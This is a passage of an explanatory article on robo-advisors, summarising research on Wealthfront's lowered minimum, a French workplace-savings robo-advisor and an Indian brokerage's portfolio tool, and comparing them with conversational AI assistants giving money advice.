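# What robo-advisors reveal about delegating consequential personal decisions to AI

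## What a robo-advisor does and what its client hands over

A robo-advisor is a service that uses software to recommend or manage an investment portfolio based on a client's answers to a questionnaire. The first ones appeared in the mid-2000s as a cheaper alternative to human financial advisers, but few people used them for about a decade. The five largest in the United States then grew from $30.4 billion under management in 2015 to $283 billion in 2020 (Reher and Sokolinski, 2024, *Robo Advisors and Access to Wealth Management*). The four biggest US banks all offer one now.

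People have since begun asking general-purpose AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini the same money questions. Lawmakers wrote the rules on financial advice with human advisers in mind, and regulators later applied them to robo-advisors. It is still unsettled how far the same duties should apply to a chatbot that someone asks about a pension. Robo-advisors are useful evidence because they have been around long enough for economists to track who signs up and what happens to their money, and for regulators to pursue an operator that broke the rules.

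### One client, step by step

Ruth, an invented client, is a 41-year-old school secretary in Ohio with $10,000 to invest. She opens an account with Wealthfront, a Californian company that launched its service in 2011 and uses software instead of human advisers.

Ruth starts with a short questionnaire. Wealthfront's methodology paper (2024) separates her capacity to take risk from her willingness to take it. Her capacity depends on whether she will probably have enough money at retirement to cover her spending. The company projects her income growth and saving rate from her age and current income, so it can ask her fewer questions. To measure her willingness, it asks how much risk she would accept in various situations. It then gives more weight to whichever measure is more cautious, on the grounds that people tend to overstate their appetite for risk. According to Wealthfront's client help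 page *How did you create the questionnaire to determine my risk score?*, she scores below the average of her answers if she picks a bold option in one question and a timid one in the next.

The result is a risk score between 0.5 and 10, in steps of half a point, which gives 20 possible scores. Wealthfront keeps seven sets of ready-made portfolios, with one portfolio for each score: three sets for ordinary taxable accounts at different tax levels, three for residents of California, and one for retirement accounts. That makes 140 portfolios, and Ruth's answers determine which one Wealthfront recommends. Anybody with the same score and tax group gets the same recommendation.

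The portfolio itself is a list of percentages to hold in index funds, which are funds that buy everything in a published list of stocks or bonds and make no attempt to pick winners. Hers will contain between five and eight broad types of asset, such as US stocks, foreign stocks and government bonds. Wealthfront finds the percentages by solving a problem that the economist Harry Markowitz set out in 1952:

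maximise μ′w, subject to w′Σw = σ², w ≥ 0 and weights that sum to 1

Here *w* is the list of percentages, μ the return that the company expects from each type of asset after tax and fund costs, Σ a table of how much each type's returns vary and how much they vary together, and σ the volatility that the whole portfolio should have. The formula picks the mix with the highest expected return for a given level of risk, and solving it at 20 levels of risk gives the 20 portfolios. The method is sensitive to μ and Σ, which are estimates, and careless estimates produce lopsided portfolios. Wealthfront therefore blends its own forecasts with the returns that market prices imply, and it caps most types of asset at 35% of a portfolio and US stocks at 45%.

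Once Ruth accepts the plan, she has little left to do in the investing. Under Wealthfront's client agreement (2025), she authorizes the company to buy and sell on her behalf "without consultation with the Client" and at her own risk. She cannot tell the company to buy a particular fund at a particular time. She may ask for different percentages or choose other funds from a menu, but the agreement treats these choices as suggestions that the company need not follow exactly. She agrees to keep her details up to date and accepts that the plan may not suit her if she doesn't. She also agrees to settle disputes through private arbitration instead of the courts, and to accept amendments that take effect when the company posts them on its site. She still owns the investments, receives monthly statements, and can withdraw her money or leave whenever she likes.

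From then on the software maintains the percentages. Suppose Ruth holds $6,000 in stock funds and $4,000 in bond funds, and stocks rise by 20% while bonds stay flat. Stocks now make up $7,200 of her $11,200, or 64%, which is more risk than her score calls for. Rebalancing means selling $480 of stock funds and buying bond funds with the proceeds, which brings her back to 60%. Wealthfront does this when the drift is large enough to justify a trade, but it first tries to correct the drift with dividends and new deposits, since selling at a profit can leave Ruth with a tax bill.

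Ruth pays 0.25% of her balance a year for this service, or about $2.05 a month on a $10,000 account, according to Wealthfront's *Client Relationship Summary* (2025). The index funds also have small running costs, which go to the fund companies. Citing a 2020 industry report, Wealthfront says many human advisers charge an average of 1% a year and take no account under $1 million. Wealthfront competes with these advisers, so its comparison deserves some caution. But *Robo-Advising* (2020), a survey of the field by the economists D'Acunto and Rossi, also reports that human advisers have limited hours and spend them on wealthier households. At 1%, Ruth would pay $100 a year if she could find a human adviser willing to take her account.

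Human advisers do not set an especially high standard either. D'Acunto and Rossi cite a study in which accounts with an adviser did worse than accounts without one, largely because the advisers traded more often and earned commissions on the trades. Another study found that advisers make the same mistakes with their own savings as with their clients'. Clients mostly seem to want human advisers to offer an expert opinion, make the decision for them, and give them peace of mind.

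### The finance behind the portfolio

Diversification means holding many investments that don't all rise and fall together, so that gains on some partly offset losses on others. If two stocks each swing by 20% in a typical year and move independently, a portfolio split equally between them swings by √(0.5² × 20² + 0.5² × 20²), or about 14%, and its expected return is the average of the two. Diversification cannot remove the risk that all stocks share, such as a recession. Private investors diversify rather little on their own. In one large sample of clients at a US brokerage in the 1990s, the median client held three stocks. Reher and Sokolinski found that Wealthfront's portfolios carry very little of the risk that diversification can remove, at every risk score.

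The equity share is the fraction of a portfolio held in stocks, also called equities. Stocks carry a risk premium, the extra return investors expect on average for holding something risky instead of something safe, such as short-term government debt. A portfolio with a higher equity share earns more of that premium on average but loses more in a crash.

To compare portfolios that differ in both return and risk, economists use the Sharpe ratio: the return above the safe rate, divided by volatility. With a safe rate of 3%:

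- Portfolio A returns 8% with 20% volatility: (8 − 3) ÷ 20 = 0.25
- Portfolio B returns 7% with 10% volatility: (7 − 3) ÷ 10 = 0.40

A earns more, but B earns more per unit of risk. The ratio doesn't measure whether the amount of risk suits the person, and someone who needs the money next spring should probably hold neither.

A glide path is a plan for changing the share of a portfolio held in stocks as the investor ages, usually downwards. A 25-year-old who loses money in a crash has decades of wages ahead to make up the loss, unlike a 64-year-old. Target-date funds, which people choose by the year they expect to retire, follow a glide path automatically. Reher and Sokolinski describe Wealthfront's portfolios as having a "double glide path", because the share held in stocks falls with age among clients of equal wealth and rises with wealth among clients of equal age.

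That describes differences between clients, though, not what happens to any one client over time. Wealthfront tells its customers that a client's target stays the same unless she changes it or the company revises its portfolios. Only some products, such as its college savings accounts, shift automatically. So Ruth at 60 could still have the risk score she got at 41. The company writes every quarter to ask whether anything has changed, and it is up to her to answer.

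### Full delegation, advice-only services and hybrids

Ruth has handed over nearly everything, and many robo-advisors ask for much less. D’Acunto and Rossi classify the services on four dimensions.

Personalisation is how much of the client's situation enters the advice. A target-date fund uses only the client's age. Wealthfront's questionnaire covers more, but such services still sort people into broad groups and typically disregard circumstances like a child's approaching college fees. Involvement is how often the client has to act: she may approve every trade, or approve one plan at the start and nothing after it. Discretion is her power to depart from what the software proposes. A client who never approves a trade may still have discretion if she can raise or lower her risk within limits. D'Acunto and Rossi treat discretion as a political choice as much as a technical one, since a service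 that allows none comes close to deciding for people what is good for them. Human contact is whether a client can talk to a person about her money.

Three arrangements recur in the research, and the dimensions separate them:

| | Full delegation | Advice-only service | Hybrid robo-advisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Wealthfront | A portfolio tool at an Indian brokerage | Vanguard Personal Advisor Services |
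| Personalisation | Risk score and tax group | Starts from the stocks the client already owns | Risk and demographic groups, plus an adviser's adjustments |
| Involvement | Accepts a plan once | Approves the trades, with one click for a batch | Agrees a plan with an adviser |
| Discretion | Little | Wide; the client may ignore the advice | Some, by way of the adviser |
| Human contact | Customer support only | None needed | An adviser at sign-up and for important questions |

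Under full delegation, the software trades for the client without asking each time. D'Acunto and Rossi prefer to call these services "robo-managers" because they give hardly any advice after the first day. An advice-only service recommends actions, and the client accepts or ignores each one. Clients of a hybrid robo-advisor can also talk to a human adviser. A hybrid can trade for its clients, as Vanguard's does, or leave the trading to them.

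The boundaries between these categories are not sharp. When D'Acunto and Rossi wrote, Wealthfront allowed its clients little discretion. It now lets them alter the recommended percentages, though its contract reserves the final say for the company. Rühr, Streich and colleagues offer a simpler scheme with two scales, one for how much of the decision the software automates and one for how much the client delegates. The two levels can differ, as with the Indian tool, which computes every trade but leaves every decision to the investor.

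### The legal terms

Suitability is the rule that a recommendation must fit the client's goals, finances and willingness to take risk. A robo-advisor uses a questionnaire to gather the information it needs to comply.

A fiduciary duty is a legal duty to act in another person's best interest. One part, the duty of loyalty, forbids an adviser to put its own interest ahead of the client's and requires it to disclose conflicts fully. The other, the duty of care, requires competent advice based on a reasonable understanding of the client, and monitoring where the two have agreed on it. Wealthfront owes Ruth both duties because it is an investment adviser registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator. In its *Client Relationship Summary*, Wealthfront tells clients that it must "put your interests ahead of our own", and then lists its conflicts. One is a programme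 that lends out clients' securities for a fee. Wealthfront companies keep half of the net income, which gives them a reason to approve clients for it.

Regulated advice is a personal recommendation that only an authorised or registered firm may give, and the firm is answerable for it. Guidance is general information about options, without a personal recommendation, such as "Index funds spread risk cheaply." If a firm told Ruth to put her $10,000 into a particular index fund, that would be regulated advice. Much of what people ask an adviser falls somewhere between the two.

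### Why the choice is consequential

Financial errors compound. If Ruth's $10,000 grows at 6% a year, she has about $57,400 after 30 years. At 5% she has about $43,200. Losing one percentage point a year to fees, idle cash or an overly cautious portfolio costs her a quarter of the final sum. D'Acunto and Rossi point out in an article for Brookings, a US research institute, that slight differences in how much a household saves each month can also become large differences in wealth.

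The errors also show up late. Robo-advisors are meant to improve people's finances over decades, but the researchers who study them often have only a few years or even months of data. By the time Ruth learns that her savings fall short, she may have few working years left to make up the difference.

Ruth will struggle to notice such a loss while it is happening. Suppose her portfolio's returns vary by 12% in a typical year and a mistake costs her one percentage point a year. Statisticians usually want an effect to be about twice its standard error before they accept it. If each year's returns are independent, Ruth would need (2 × 12 ÷ 1)² = 576 years of statements to detect the loss from her own returns alone. She could detect it far sooner by comparing her portfolio with an index portfolio of equal risk, but she would have to know which comparison to make. D'Acunto and Rossi report that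 most investors do not know how much they pay for advice, even though a fee is the easiest of these losses to look up.

### How a conversational assistant differs

Suppose Ruth skips the questionnaire and asks a conversational assistant what to do with her $10,000. No one has decided in advance what she must disclose, so she may give her age but forget to mention $6,000 of credit-card debt at 24% interest. Whether the debt comes up depends on how the conversation goes.

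If the debt does come up, the assistant has an advantage over Wealthfront, because paying it off would be worth more to her than any of the 140 portfolios. Most robo-advisors work on one problem at a time and barely address mortgages, student loans or the timing of large purchases. D'Acunto and Rossi, writing for Brookings, see a danger in this, since good investment advice can leave a household worse off if it leads the household to save less. Human advisers at least try to consider a household's finances as a whole, and a conversational assistant can too, because it takes questions on any subject.

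The drawback of an AI assistant is that nobody can write down in advance what it will recommend. With a robo-advisor of Wealthfront's type, an examiner could run every combination of answers through the scoring rule and inspect the resulting portfolios. D'Acunto and Rossi count this among the advantages of robo-advisors over human advisers, since firms can review hardwired decisions and explain them consistently to clients and regulators. An assistant has no fixed rule for turning answers into a portfolio. It composes each reply afresh, and the result can change with the wording of the question, the earlier conversation and the version of the model. Two people in Ruth's exact position may get different advice. In this respect the assistant is closer to a human adviser than to a robo-advisor, although a tester can put the same question to it ten thousand times and count how often each answer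 comes up.

On the four dimensions, it has wide discretion, involves no human contact, and only gives advice unless Ruth connects it to her brokerage account and lets it trade. Its personalisation depends on what she thinks to tell it. She has not signed an advisory agreement with the company that runs it, and she has no reason to expect a quarterly email asking whether her circumstances have changed.

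## Wealthfront's lower minimum: who signs up when automated advice gets cheaper

Until July 7, 2015, Wealthfront required at least $5,000 to open an account, so someone with only $10,000 would have had to put in at least half of it. That day, the company cut the minimum to $500 without warning. Reher and Sokolinski obtained its deposit records from December 2014 to February 2016, so they could see who joined after the cut.

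The old $5,000 minimum had kept out a lot of people. The median US household held about $17,000 in liquid assets (cash, savings, retirement accounts, funds and shares), so the minimum was 30% of a typical household's financial wealth, and 37% of households had less than $5,000. Lowering the minimum did not change the fee, since Wealthfront charged nothing on accounts under $10,000 at the time. Three of the other four large services also required at least $5,000. Betterment had no minimum, but it charged $3 a month on accounts under $10,000 unless the client deposited $100 every month. That fee came to 7.2% a year on a $500 account.

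### Separating the cut from everything else

Reher and Sokolinski used a difference-in-differences design, which measures how much more one group changed than a comparison group that the event should not have affected. Counting new clients before and after the cut in the minimum would prove little, because robo-advisors were already growing fast and Wealthfront ran a television campaign that peaked at about $3 million a month just before the cut.

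Their treated group, which they call the middle class, has between $1,000 and $42,000 in liquid assets. That covers the second and third fifths of the US population by wealth. The control group has more than $42,000 and could already afford the old minimum. Anything that drew both groups equally, such as publicity or a rising stock market, cancels out. The simplest version of their estimate is:

New = μ·Middle + ψX + ϱ + u

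*New* is 1 for a client who joined after the cut and 0 for one who joined before. *Middle* is 1 for a middle-class client. *X* stands for income, age, state and attitude to risk, ϱ for the growth that everyone shares, and *u* for anything else that affects when a client joined. The quantity of interest is μ, the extra probability that a middle-class client joined after the cut.

Of about 2,250 middle-class clients in the records, some 71% joined after Wealthfront cut its minimum, compared with 50% of other clients. Part of this raw 21-point gap reflects income and the other traits in *X*. After adjusting for these, Reher and Sokolinski estimate μ at 14 to 15 points.

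Monthly sign-ups among middle-class and rich savers followed the same trend until June 2015 and diverged in July, so the estimate does not seem to reflect middle-class savers already joining faster. Wealthfront spent more on advertising in wealthier areas, and the effect on the middle class was no larger where it spent more. Its nearest rivals kept gaining clients at about the same pace, so Wealthfront's new clients do not seem to have come from them. Among people who had tried Wealthfront's free portfolio review, some of whom never became clients, the effect was a little smaller, at 10.6 points.

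### Who came in

Middle-class savers made up about 15% of the clients who joined before the cut and 30% of those who joined after it. The unrounded increase is 16 points, or 107%. The share from the poorest fifth did not change. People in that group had less than $1,000, so even the new minimum would have required at least half of their money.

The first deposits are good evidence that the minimum had been the obstacle. Before the cut, 55% of middle-class clients opened their accounts with $5,000 or slightly more. This pattern, which economists call bunching, suggests that many of them wanted to invest less but had to meet the minimum. After the cut, only 9% started at $5,000, and the median first deposit in this group fell to $2,000. By the end of February 2016, 97% of the middle-class newcomers still had their accounts and 72% had added money, so most were not just trying the service out.

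*Automated Financial Management* (Reher and Sun, 2019), an earlier study of the same cut in the minimum, found that total deposits rose on balance too, and that people with poorly diversified portfolios were more likely to open an account. The second finding is encouraging because those people have the most to gain.

Still, Reher and Sokolinski's word "democratizes" is generous. The median newcomer across all classes had $100,000 in liquid assets and an income of $90,000. Reher and Sokolinski estimate that the lower minimum roughly doubled the number of middle-class clients but raised the total by only 13%. Most of the people who joined Wealthfront in those months were well off and would have joined anyway.

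### What access is worth

To find out whether the newcomers were better off, Reher and Sokolinski built a life-cycle model, a standard tool for studying how people save. A simulated investor starts at 25 and retires after 65. Each year she earns a wage that may rise, fall or, rarely, drop to zero, and she decides how much to spend and how much to put into risky investments. She can manage those investments herself or, if she has enough to meet its minimum, hand them to the robo-advisor.

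The two options differ according to what real people held. Wealthfront's free review tool had recorded clients' and would-be clients' outside brokerage accounts, along with the portfolio that the company would have given each of them. For the 354 middle-class accounts, the averages were:

| | Managing alone | Robo-advisor |
|---|---|---|
| Expected return a year | 8.0% | 10.2% |
| Volatility | 20.9% | 13.7% |
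| Volatility that diversification could remove | 14.6% | 3.4% |
| Sharpe ratio | 0.45 | 0.75 |

The people managing their own money mostly held individual stocks and actively managed funds. With these numbers, everyone in the model would choose the robo-advisor if there were no minimum. With a $5,000 minimum, the investor waits until she has $25,000 to $30,000, because with less than that the deposit would put too much of her money at risk. Ruth, with $10,000, would have been managing on her own.

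The model measures the gain in spending. It asks what percentage rise in yearly consumption, for life, would make an investor under the old minimum as well off as she is under the new one:

q = (V₅₀₀ ÷ V₅₀₀₀)^(1/(1−γ)) − 1

Here V is the investor's expected lifetime utility under each minimum, and γ is her risk aversion, which Reher and Sokolinski set at 4. Among the middle-class investors who join because of the lower minimum, q averages 0.77%, so a person who spends $40,000 a year would value the change at about $308 a year. Economists usually consider a gain above 0.5% worth having.

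Investors aged 56 to 65 gain 1.68%, about three times the 0.58% gained by those aged 25 to 35. A young person shut out by a $5,000 minimum will probably save enough to meet it soon. In the simulations, a 25-year-old with $6,000 waits for about 3% of her working life, while a 55-year-old with the same savings waits for about half of her remaining working years and may never qualify.

Reher and Sokolinski then removed the robo portfolio's advantages one at a time and changed their assumption about what the client would have held without it.

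| Version of the model | Gain in lifetime consumption |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.77% |
| Robo portfolio no better diversified than the client's own | 0.22% |
| Robo portfolio with no more bond exposure than the client's own | 0.20% |
| Robo portfolio that ignores age and wealth | 0.24% |
| Client would otherwise hold a stock index fund | 0.72% |
| Client would otherwise hold a target-date fund | 0.23% |

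Taking away better diversification removes about 70% of the gain, and taking away the extra bonds instead removes slightly more. The gain therefore can't be split into separate shares for each feature, because each is worth less without the others.

For advice more broadly, the most useful comparison is with a target-date fund. A saver who would otherwise have bought one gains only 0.23% from the robo-advisor, so a fund chosen by retirement year alone would have captured roughly 70% of the benefit. Vanguard's target-date funds had a $1,000 minimum. Ruth would have gotten most of the algorithm's benefit if a friend or a chatbot had told her to buy one.

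### How much weight the welfare figure can bear

The participation finding is solid, but the welfare estimate rests on more assumptions and changed considerably between versions. In their March 2022 draft, *Automation and Inequality in Wealth Management*, Reher and Sokolinski estimated that the lower minimum raised middle-class participation by 110% and produced a welfare gain of 2%. In the published paper, the participation estimate was almost the same, at 108%, but the welfare gain was less than half as large.

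Reuter (2022), in *Discussion of "Automation and Inequality in Wealth Management"*, was puzzled by the 2% figure at the time. He asked how a median investment of $2,000, out of $18,000 in liquid assets, could matter so much. His question still applies to some extent at 0.77%. By the study's estimate, a middle-class investor would earn about 7 points more a year by investing as efficiently as the robo-advisor at the same risk. On $2,000 that is roughly $150 a year, about half of the $308 in the example above. The rest has to come from money that clients add later. Most did add some, but the records cover less than eight months.

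The records also provide little information about older savers. The middle-class newcomers had a median age of 28, so few can have been over 55. The 1.68% gain is predicted for people who hardly appear among Wealthfront's clients. Averaged over the newcomers' actual ages, the gain would be nearer 0.6%.

The returns are also expected rather than observed, based on average premiums on stocks and bonds between 1960 and 2017. Falling interest rates after the early 1980s raised bond prices for much of that period, and savers cannot count on that happening again. This is important because the extra bonds are one of the two features that matter most.

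Reuter's larger complaint is that the sample is self-selected. Wealthfront's clients had heard of robo-advisors, trusted them and expected to benefit. Even the people in the portfolio data who never joined had been curious enough to give the company access to their brokerage accounts. The study therefore estimates the effect on people who chose to use the service. A policymaker would want to know the effect of offering it to everyone, including people who distrust algorithms or overrate their own stock-picking. Reuter thinks both attitudes would shrink the group that benefits. He also asks why households would recognize that a robo-advisor beats their own investing but not that a target-date fund does too.

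Reher and Sokolinski accept that the clients they study are probably more sophisticated than the average American. They argue that the welfare gain is therefore a lower bound for the general population, since less skilled investors would gain more from the same portfolio, and that the effect on participation is an upper bound. The lower bound holds only for people who sign up and stay. As they acknowledge in a footnote, other research has found that strongly biased investors tend to choose apps that feed their biases, which a dull portfolio of index funds does not.

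Reher and Sokolinski's own model offers some support for Reuter. It assumes that everyone knows what the robo-advisor offers and trusts it, and it predicts that 43% of newcomers after the cut would be middle class, but the actual share was below a third. Reher and Sokolinski consider the fit good for such a simple model, and it is good for the clients who joined before the cut. But the shortfall among newcomers would make sense if many middle-class savers who could now afford the service had never heard of it or did not want it.

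### Wealth, age and knowledge

Robo-advisors are often sold as a product for the young, and Wealthfront's clients averaged about 35. But after Wealthfront cut its minimum, older and younger middle-class savers signed up at similar rates. In this evidence, wealth affected who signed up more than age did, at least before the cut, and it still mattered afterward below $1,000.

The role of financial knowledge is harder to determine. Many of the clients in Reher and Sokolinski's sample had invested in the stock market before they joined, unlike most middle-class Americans. Yet Reher and Sokolinski cite research showing that less financially literate investors struggle to bring their portfolios back to the right level of risk, the task the software does best. So the people who would benefit most from automatic rebalancing are probably less likely to look for it.

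In a survey by the economists Rossi and Utkus, investors wanted robo-advisors more to improve their investing than to get peace of mind. People seem to want something different from a human adviser. Potential customers also have to know that robo-advisors exist. Reuter found that 42% of US households in a 2016 national survey used the internet when making decisions about saving and investing, but the question covers any kind of online information, and he doubts that much can be learned from it about robo-advice. Removing the minimum does not guarantee demand, either. Take-up was low in French workplace savings plans, even though employees already had an account.

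### The market since 2015

When it cut its minimum, Wealthfront managed $2.4 billion and was the largest US robo-advisor that did not belong to a bigger financial firm. It went public in the quarter that ended in January 2026, with $94.1 billion on its platform (Wealthfront, 2026). For June, it reported $99.1 billion and 1.49 million clients (Wealthfront, 2026). Only $54.3 billion of that was in investment accounts, and the rest was cash, which clients keep there much as they would in a savings account.

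The investment accounts had grown by $13.6 billion, or 33%, in a year. Clients deposited a net $342 million into them in May and $399 million in June. If those months are typical, rising markets produced most of the growth. General chatbots have spread far faster, and within a few years of ChatGPT's release they had more than a hundred times as many users as Wealthfront had clients.

Small accounts bring in little money. At today's fee of 0.25%, a client with $2,000 pays $5 a year. When Wealthfront lowered the minimum over a decade ago, it presented the move as a bet that such clients would eventually become profitable. In the quarter it reported in September 2026, its assets were up 12% from a year earlier and its revenue was up 1%, according to Insider Monkey's *Wealthfront (WLTH) Tops $100 Billion in Platform Assets*.

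Goldman Sachs had hoped that its robo-advisor, Marcus Invest, would attract new clients with as little as $1,000, but in April 2024 it agreed to transfer the accounts to Betterment. Goldman said publicly that Marcus wanted to concentrate on savings accounts and certificates of deposit, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Goldman Sachs Continues Retail Fintech Retreat* (2024). ThinkAdvisor's *Goldman Ditches Robo-Investing in Sale to Betterment* (2024) adds that the service never gained much traction and that the sale would free resources for wealthier clients. Betterment had about $45 billion in assets at the time, roughly double its total at the end of 2020, according to Bloomberg Law's *Goldman Ditches Robo-Investing for Masses in Sale to Betterment* (2024).

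Other firms are still entering the market. Shaw (2026) reported in August, in *Why Edward Jones is finally chasing next-gen investors with a hybrid robo*, that Edward Jones, a US brokerage with a large network of branch advisers, has built its new hybrid robo-advisor around those advisers, in competition with Fidelity and Vanguard.

In October 2026, M1, an investing app based in Chicago, launched M1 Advisor, an AI adviser with no human advisers behind it, for households that wealth managers turn away. It will charge no advisory fee through 2027, according to Cohen (2026), in *M1 Advisor bets AI can serve clients wealth managers turn away*. M1 Advisor is a registered investment adviser, so its clients have the same fiduciary protection as Ruth has at Wealthfront.

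## A French savings plan and an Indian brokerage: advice the client may ignore

Unlike Ruth at Wealthfront, the client of an advice-only service controls every trade, but she may lose money by ignoring good advice or acting on it too late. Economists have looked for such losses among French employees, customers of an Indian brokerage and a German one, and volunteers in an online experiment.

### The robo-advisor in French workplace savings

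Many French companies pay part of their employees' compensation into a savings plan every year. Employees divide the money among funds the employer offers and usually can't withdraw it for five years, or in some plans until they retire. They got no dedicated advice on how to invest it until August 2017, when a large asset manager that runs such plans introduced a robo-advisor. In *Human-Robot Interactions in Investment Decisions*, Bianchi and Brière (2024) followed the accounts of users and non-users from January 2016 to June 2021. Brière works at Amundi, whose account records the study uses. She and Bianchi state that they have no material interest in the research.

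Once an employer signs up, its employees get an email about the service. An interested saver answers questions about her attitude to risk, her financial knowledge and how long she plans to invest. The software gives her a profile and proposes a portfolio, using only the funds she could already buy. She can compare it on screen with what she holds. If she accepts, the software makes the switch, and she can reverse it the next day.

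After that the software doesn't trade unless she approves. It emails her when her portfolio has drifted too far from the target:

alert if |wᵢ − ŵᵢ| > τᵢ for at least one type of fund i

Here wᵢ is the share of her portfolio in funds of type i, ŵᵢ is the recommended share, and τᵢ is a threshold the company keeps confidential. A similar test applies to the portfolio's overall risk. If her target were 25% in stock funds and the threshold 5 points, she would get the email once stocks passed 30%. She then has to log in and approve the trades that would restore the target. Subscribers got an alert in 8.6% of months, or about once a year.

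By November 2018 the service was open to 646,884 employees at about 8,000 companies. Of these, 189,918 (29%) started the process and 14,635 (2.3%) subscribed, so more than nine in ten of the people who started did not finish. In an earlier draft, *Robo-Advising for Small Investors*, Bianchi and Brière (2021) found that savers were more likely to accept a proposal the more it differed from their current holdings. Human advisers, by contrast, tend to win clients by going along with their clients' existing beliefs.

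### Subscribers and people who nearly subscribed

People who sign up for a service like this probably differ from people who don't. Bianchi and Brière therefore compare subscribers mainly with a sample of savers who started the process and stopped, whom they call the "robo-curious". Both groups were interested enough to start, so interest alone is less likely to explain a difference between them. The estimate is a difference-in-differences, as in the Wealthfront study.

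The comparison can't rule out a cause that arises when someone subscribes. A person who has just resolved to sort out her retirement savings may subscribe and start checking her account in the same month, and she might have checked it even without subscribing. The curious also could have accepted the proposal but didn't. If some of them stopped because it contained too many stocks for their taste, part of the later gap in stockholding reflects that taste.

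Bianchi and Brière found no sign that subscribers and non-subscribers were diverging in the months before people subscribed. They got similar results when they compared subscribers with employees who had ignored the offer and with employees whose companies had not made it. That is reassuring, though nobody in these comparison groups had chosen to subscribe.

Two other tests depend less on who subscribed. Because Bianchi and Brière know the alert rule, they can work out when a curious saver would have gotten an alert and compare her behavior that month with that of a subscriber who got one. Alerts depend on markets and a fixed rule, so they are unlikely to coincide with a saver's sudden enthusiasm. The 2021 draft adds a test based on the questionnaire. The recommended share of stocks jumps at certain scores, so people just above and just below a cutoff are nearly identical but get different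 advice. Scoring just above a cutoff raised the share people held in stocks by 5 points.

### What changed after people subscribed

Subscribers paid more attention to their savings. They logged in 0.28 more times a month, compared with an average of one login, and the increase lasted beyond the month they signed up. They also changed their portfolios more often, but only by accepting the software's recommendations, not by making more trades of their own.

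Alerts had a large effect on rebalancing. In a month with an alert, subscribers were 29 percentage points more likely to rebalance than curious savers whose portfolios had drifted as far, who had a 10% chance of doing so. On average, subscribers closed about 4 points of a 6.2-point gap between their share of stocks and their target. Curious savers who traded tended to move away from their targets, for example by buying more stocks after prices had risen.

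The share of the portfolio in stocks rose by 3 points, from an average of 22%. Returns after fees rose by about 2.6% a year, a large increase on an average return of 3%. The extra stocks can't explain much of that, since they would add only 0.3% a year even if stocks beat the other funds by 10%. To measure how much came from better rebalancing, Bianchi and Brière compared subscribers with 1,295 curious savers whose stockholdings were already within 5 points of the proposal. These savers would have changed little on the first day, so any later gap should come mostly from rebalancing. The gap was 1.2% a year, a little under half of the total increase.

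Bianchi and Brière also estimated expected returns from the funds' exposure to broad market risks and again got 2.6%, which they take as evidence that the gain was not luck. But that calculation uses the returns those risks earned each month, so it rules out lucky fund choices but not a lucky period. In a footnote, they report that the gain shrinks to between 0.5% and 1% a year if they assume constant expected returns instead. They calculate that 2.6% would add about €19,000 over 17 years to the average balance of €34,811. At 0.5% to 1%, the same calculation gives roughly €3,100 to €6,400.

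The estimates also changed a good deal between versions, though the direction of the effects has been more consistent than their size. Bianchi and Brière's 2021 version, which used data ending in November 2018 and unexposed employees as the main comparison, put the rise in stocks at 8.6 points and the rise in returns at 5.4% a year.

### What savers lost by deciding for themselves

Bianchi and Brière also calculated what each subscriber would have earned if the software had made every recommended trade as soon as it sent the alert. Leaving the decision to the saver lowered returns by an average of 0.025% a year according to the paper's introduction and 0.054% according to its main analysis, or about €9 and €19 a year on the average balance. Between September 2017 and June 2021, subscribers earned 12.61% in total, and automatic trading would have earned them 12.85%. The curious savers who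 started out near their recommended portfolio earned 7.03%.

The loss was small even though subscribers rebalanced after only about 44% of the alerts. When they did rebalance, they made the recommended change 85% of the time. During the market falls of late 2018 and early 2020, when restoring the target meant buying more of what had just lost money, the average saver rebalanced after only 22.5% of alerts, compared with 48% at other times.

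Missing an alert usually costs a saver little because her portfolio has drifted only slightly from its target. If she is 6 percentage points short of her target for stocks in a month when stocks beat bonds by 2 points, she misses out on 0.12% of her balance. In a month when bonds do better, the same gap helps her.

Some savers lost far more than the average by keeping control. The loss was 0.7% a year at the 90th percentile and 2.9% at the 95th. But one saver in twenty gained at least 1.3% a year by departing from the recommendations. Age, sex and wealth explain little of this variation.

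Measuring the loss in returns also leaves out risk. Suppose stocks rise and a saver ignores the alert. She now holds more stocks than she agreed to. If prices keep rising, her inaction counts as a gain, even though she has taken more risk than she told the software she wanted.

### Who gained in France

Bianchi and Brière (2026), in *Can Robot-Advising Reduce Inequalities?*, studied who benefited in the same plans. Among subscribers, a saver with €845 gained 3.45% a year and one with €16,800 gained 2.03%. Men gained 2.86% and women 1.97%. The software doesn't take sex into account, but women reported less tolerance for risk, so it recommended fewer stocks to them. Women were also less likely than men to subscribe, and the difference grew from 2 percentage points to 4.5 when the proposal contained more stocks than they already held.

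According to Bianchi and Brière, the service shrank the gap in returns between rich and poor savers by 37% and created a gap between men and women. They calculated these effects by multiplying each group's gain by its take-up, which is around 40% in their sample. The sample overrepresents subscribers because it includes all of them but only 20,000 of the 175,342 savers who showed interest without subscribing. At the actual take-up of 2.3%, neither gap would have changed much across the plans as a whole.

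### One click at an Indian brokerage

*The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-advising* (D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi, 2018) studies a portfolio optimizer that an Indian brokerage gave its customers in July 2015, and follows its use through early 2017. The tool loads the stocks a client already owns and can add up to 15 heavily traded ones. It uses three years of daily prices to calculate the mix with the highest Sharpe ratio, then shows the client her current and proposed portfolios on a chart of risk and return. She can place all the trades with one click. Unlike the French service, the tool doesn't email clients about drift, and the median user tried it once.

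The effects depended on how many stocks the client held beforehand. Clients with one or two stocks roughly doubled that number on average, the volatility of their portfolios fell sharply, and their returns improved relative to the market. Clients with more than ten stocks ended up with slightly fewer, and their returns barely changed. But they traded more, and although the tool was free, they paid fees on their trades. Across all users, monthly fees rose by 155 rupees, or about 15%, and the increase came mostly from clients who were already diversified, the group the tool helped least.

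Only about 38% of the clients with one or two stocks held more stocks afterward. Many clients either found even a single click too much effort or didn't like what they saw.

Users of all kinds became less prone to some common mistakes. The disposition effect, the habit of selling stocks that have gained and keeping those that have lost, fell by about 30%. Some of this drop is automatic because the tool's own trades don't show this pattern.

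These results compare the same clients before and after they used the tool, so a client who had already decided to overhaul her portfolio would look like a success for the software. To deal with this, D'Acunto and colleagues used a telephone campaign in which the brokerage's human advisers called clients to promote the tool. They compared clients who picked up and used the tool during the call with clients whom an adviser called on the same day but didn't reach.

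Most of the findings survived, including the larger increase in stocks among clients who had held few. But the fall in volatility was indistinguishable from zero in this smaller sample, which weakens the central claim about diversification. The design also does not remove all self-selection, since the treated clients had to answer the phone and agree to try the tool. D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi (2019) nonetheless report lower volatility and better returns for undiversified clients in the published version.

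### Free advice at a German brokerage

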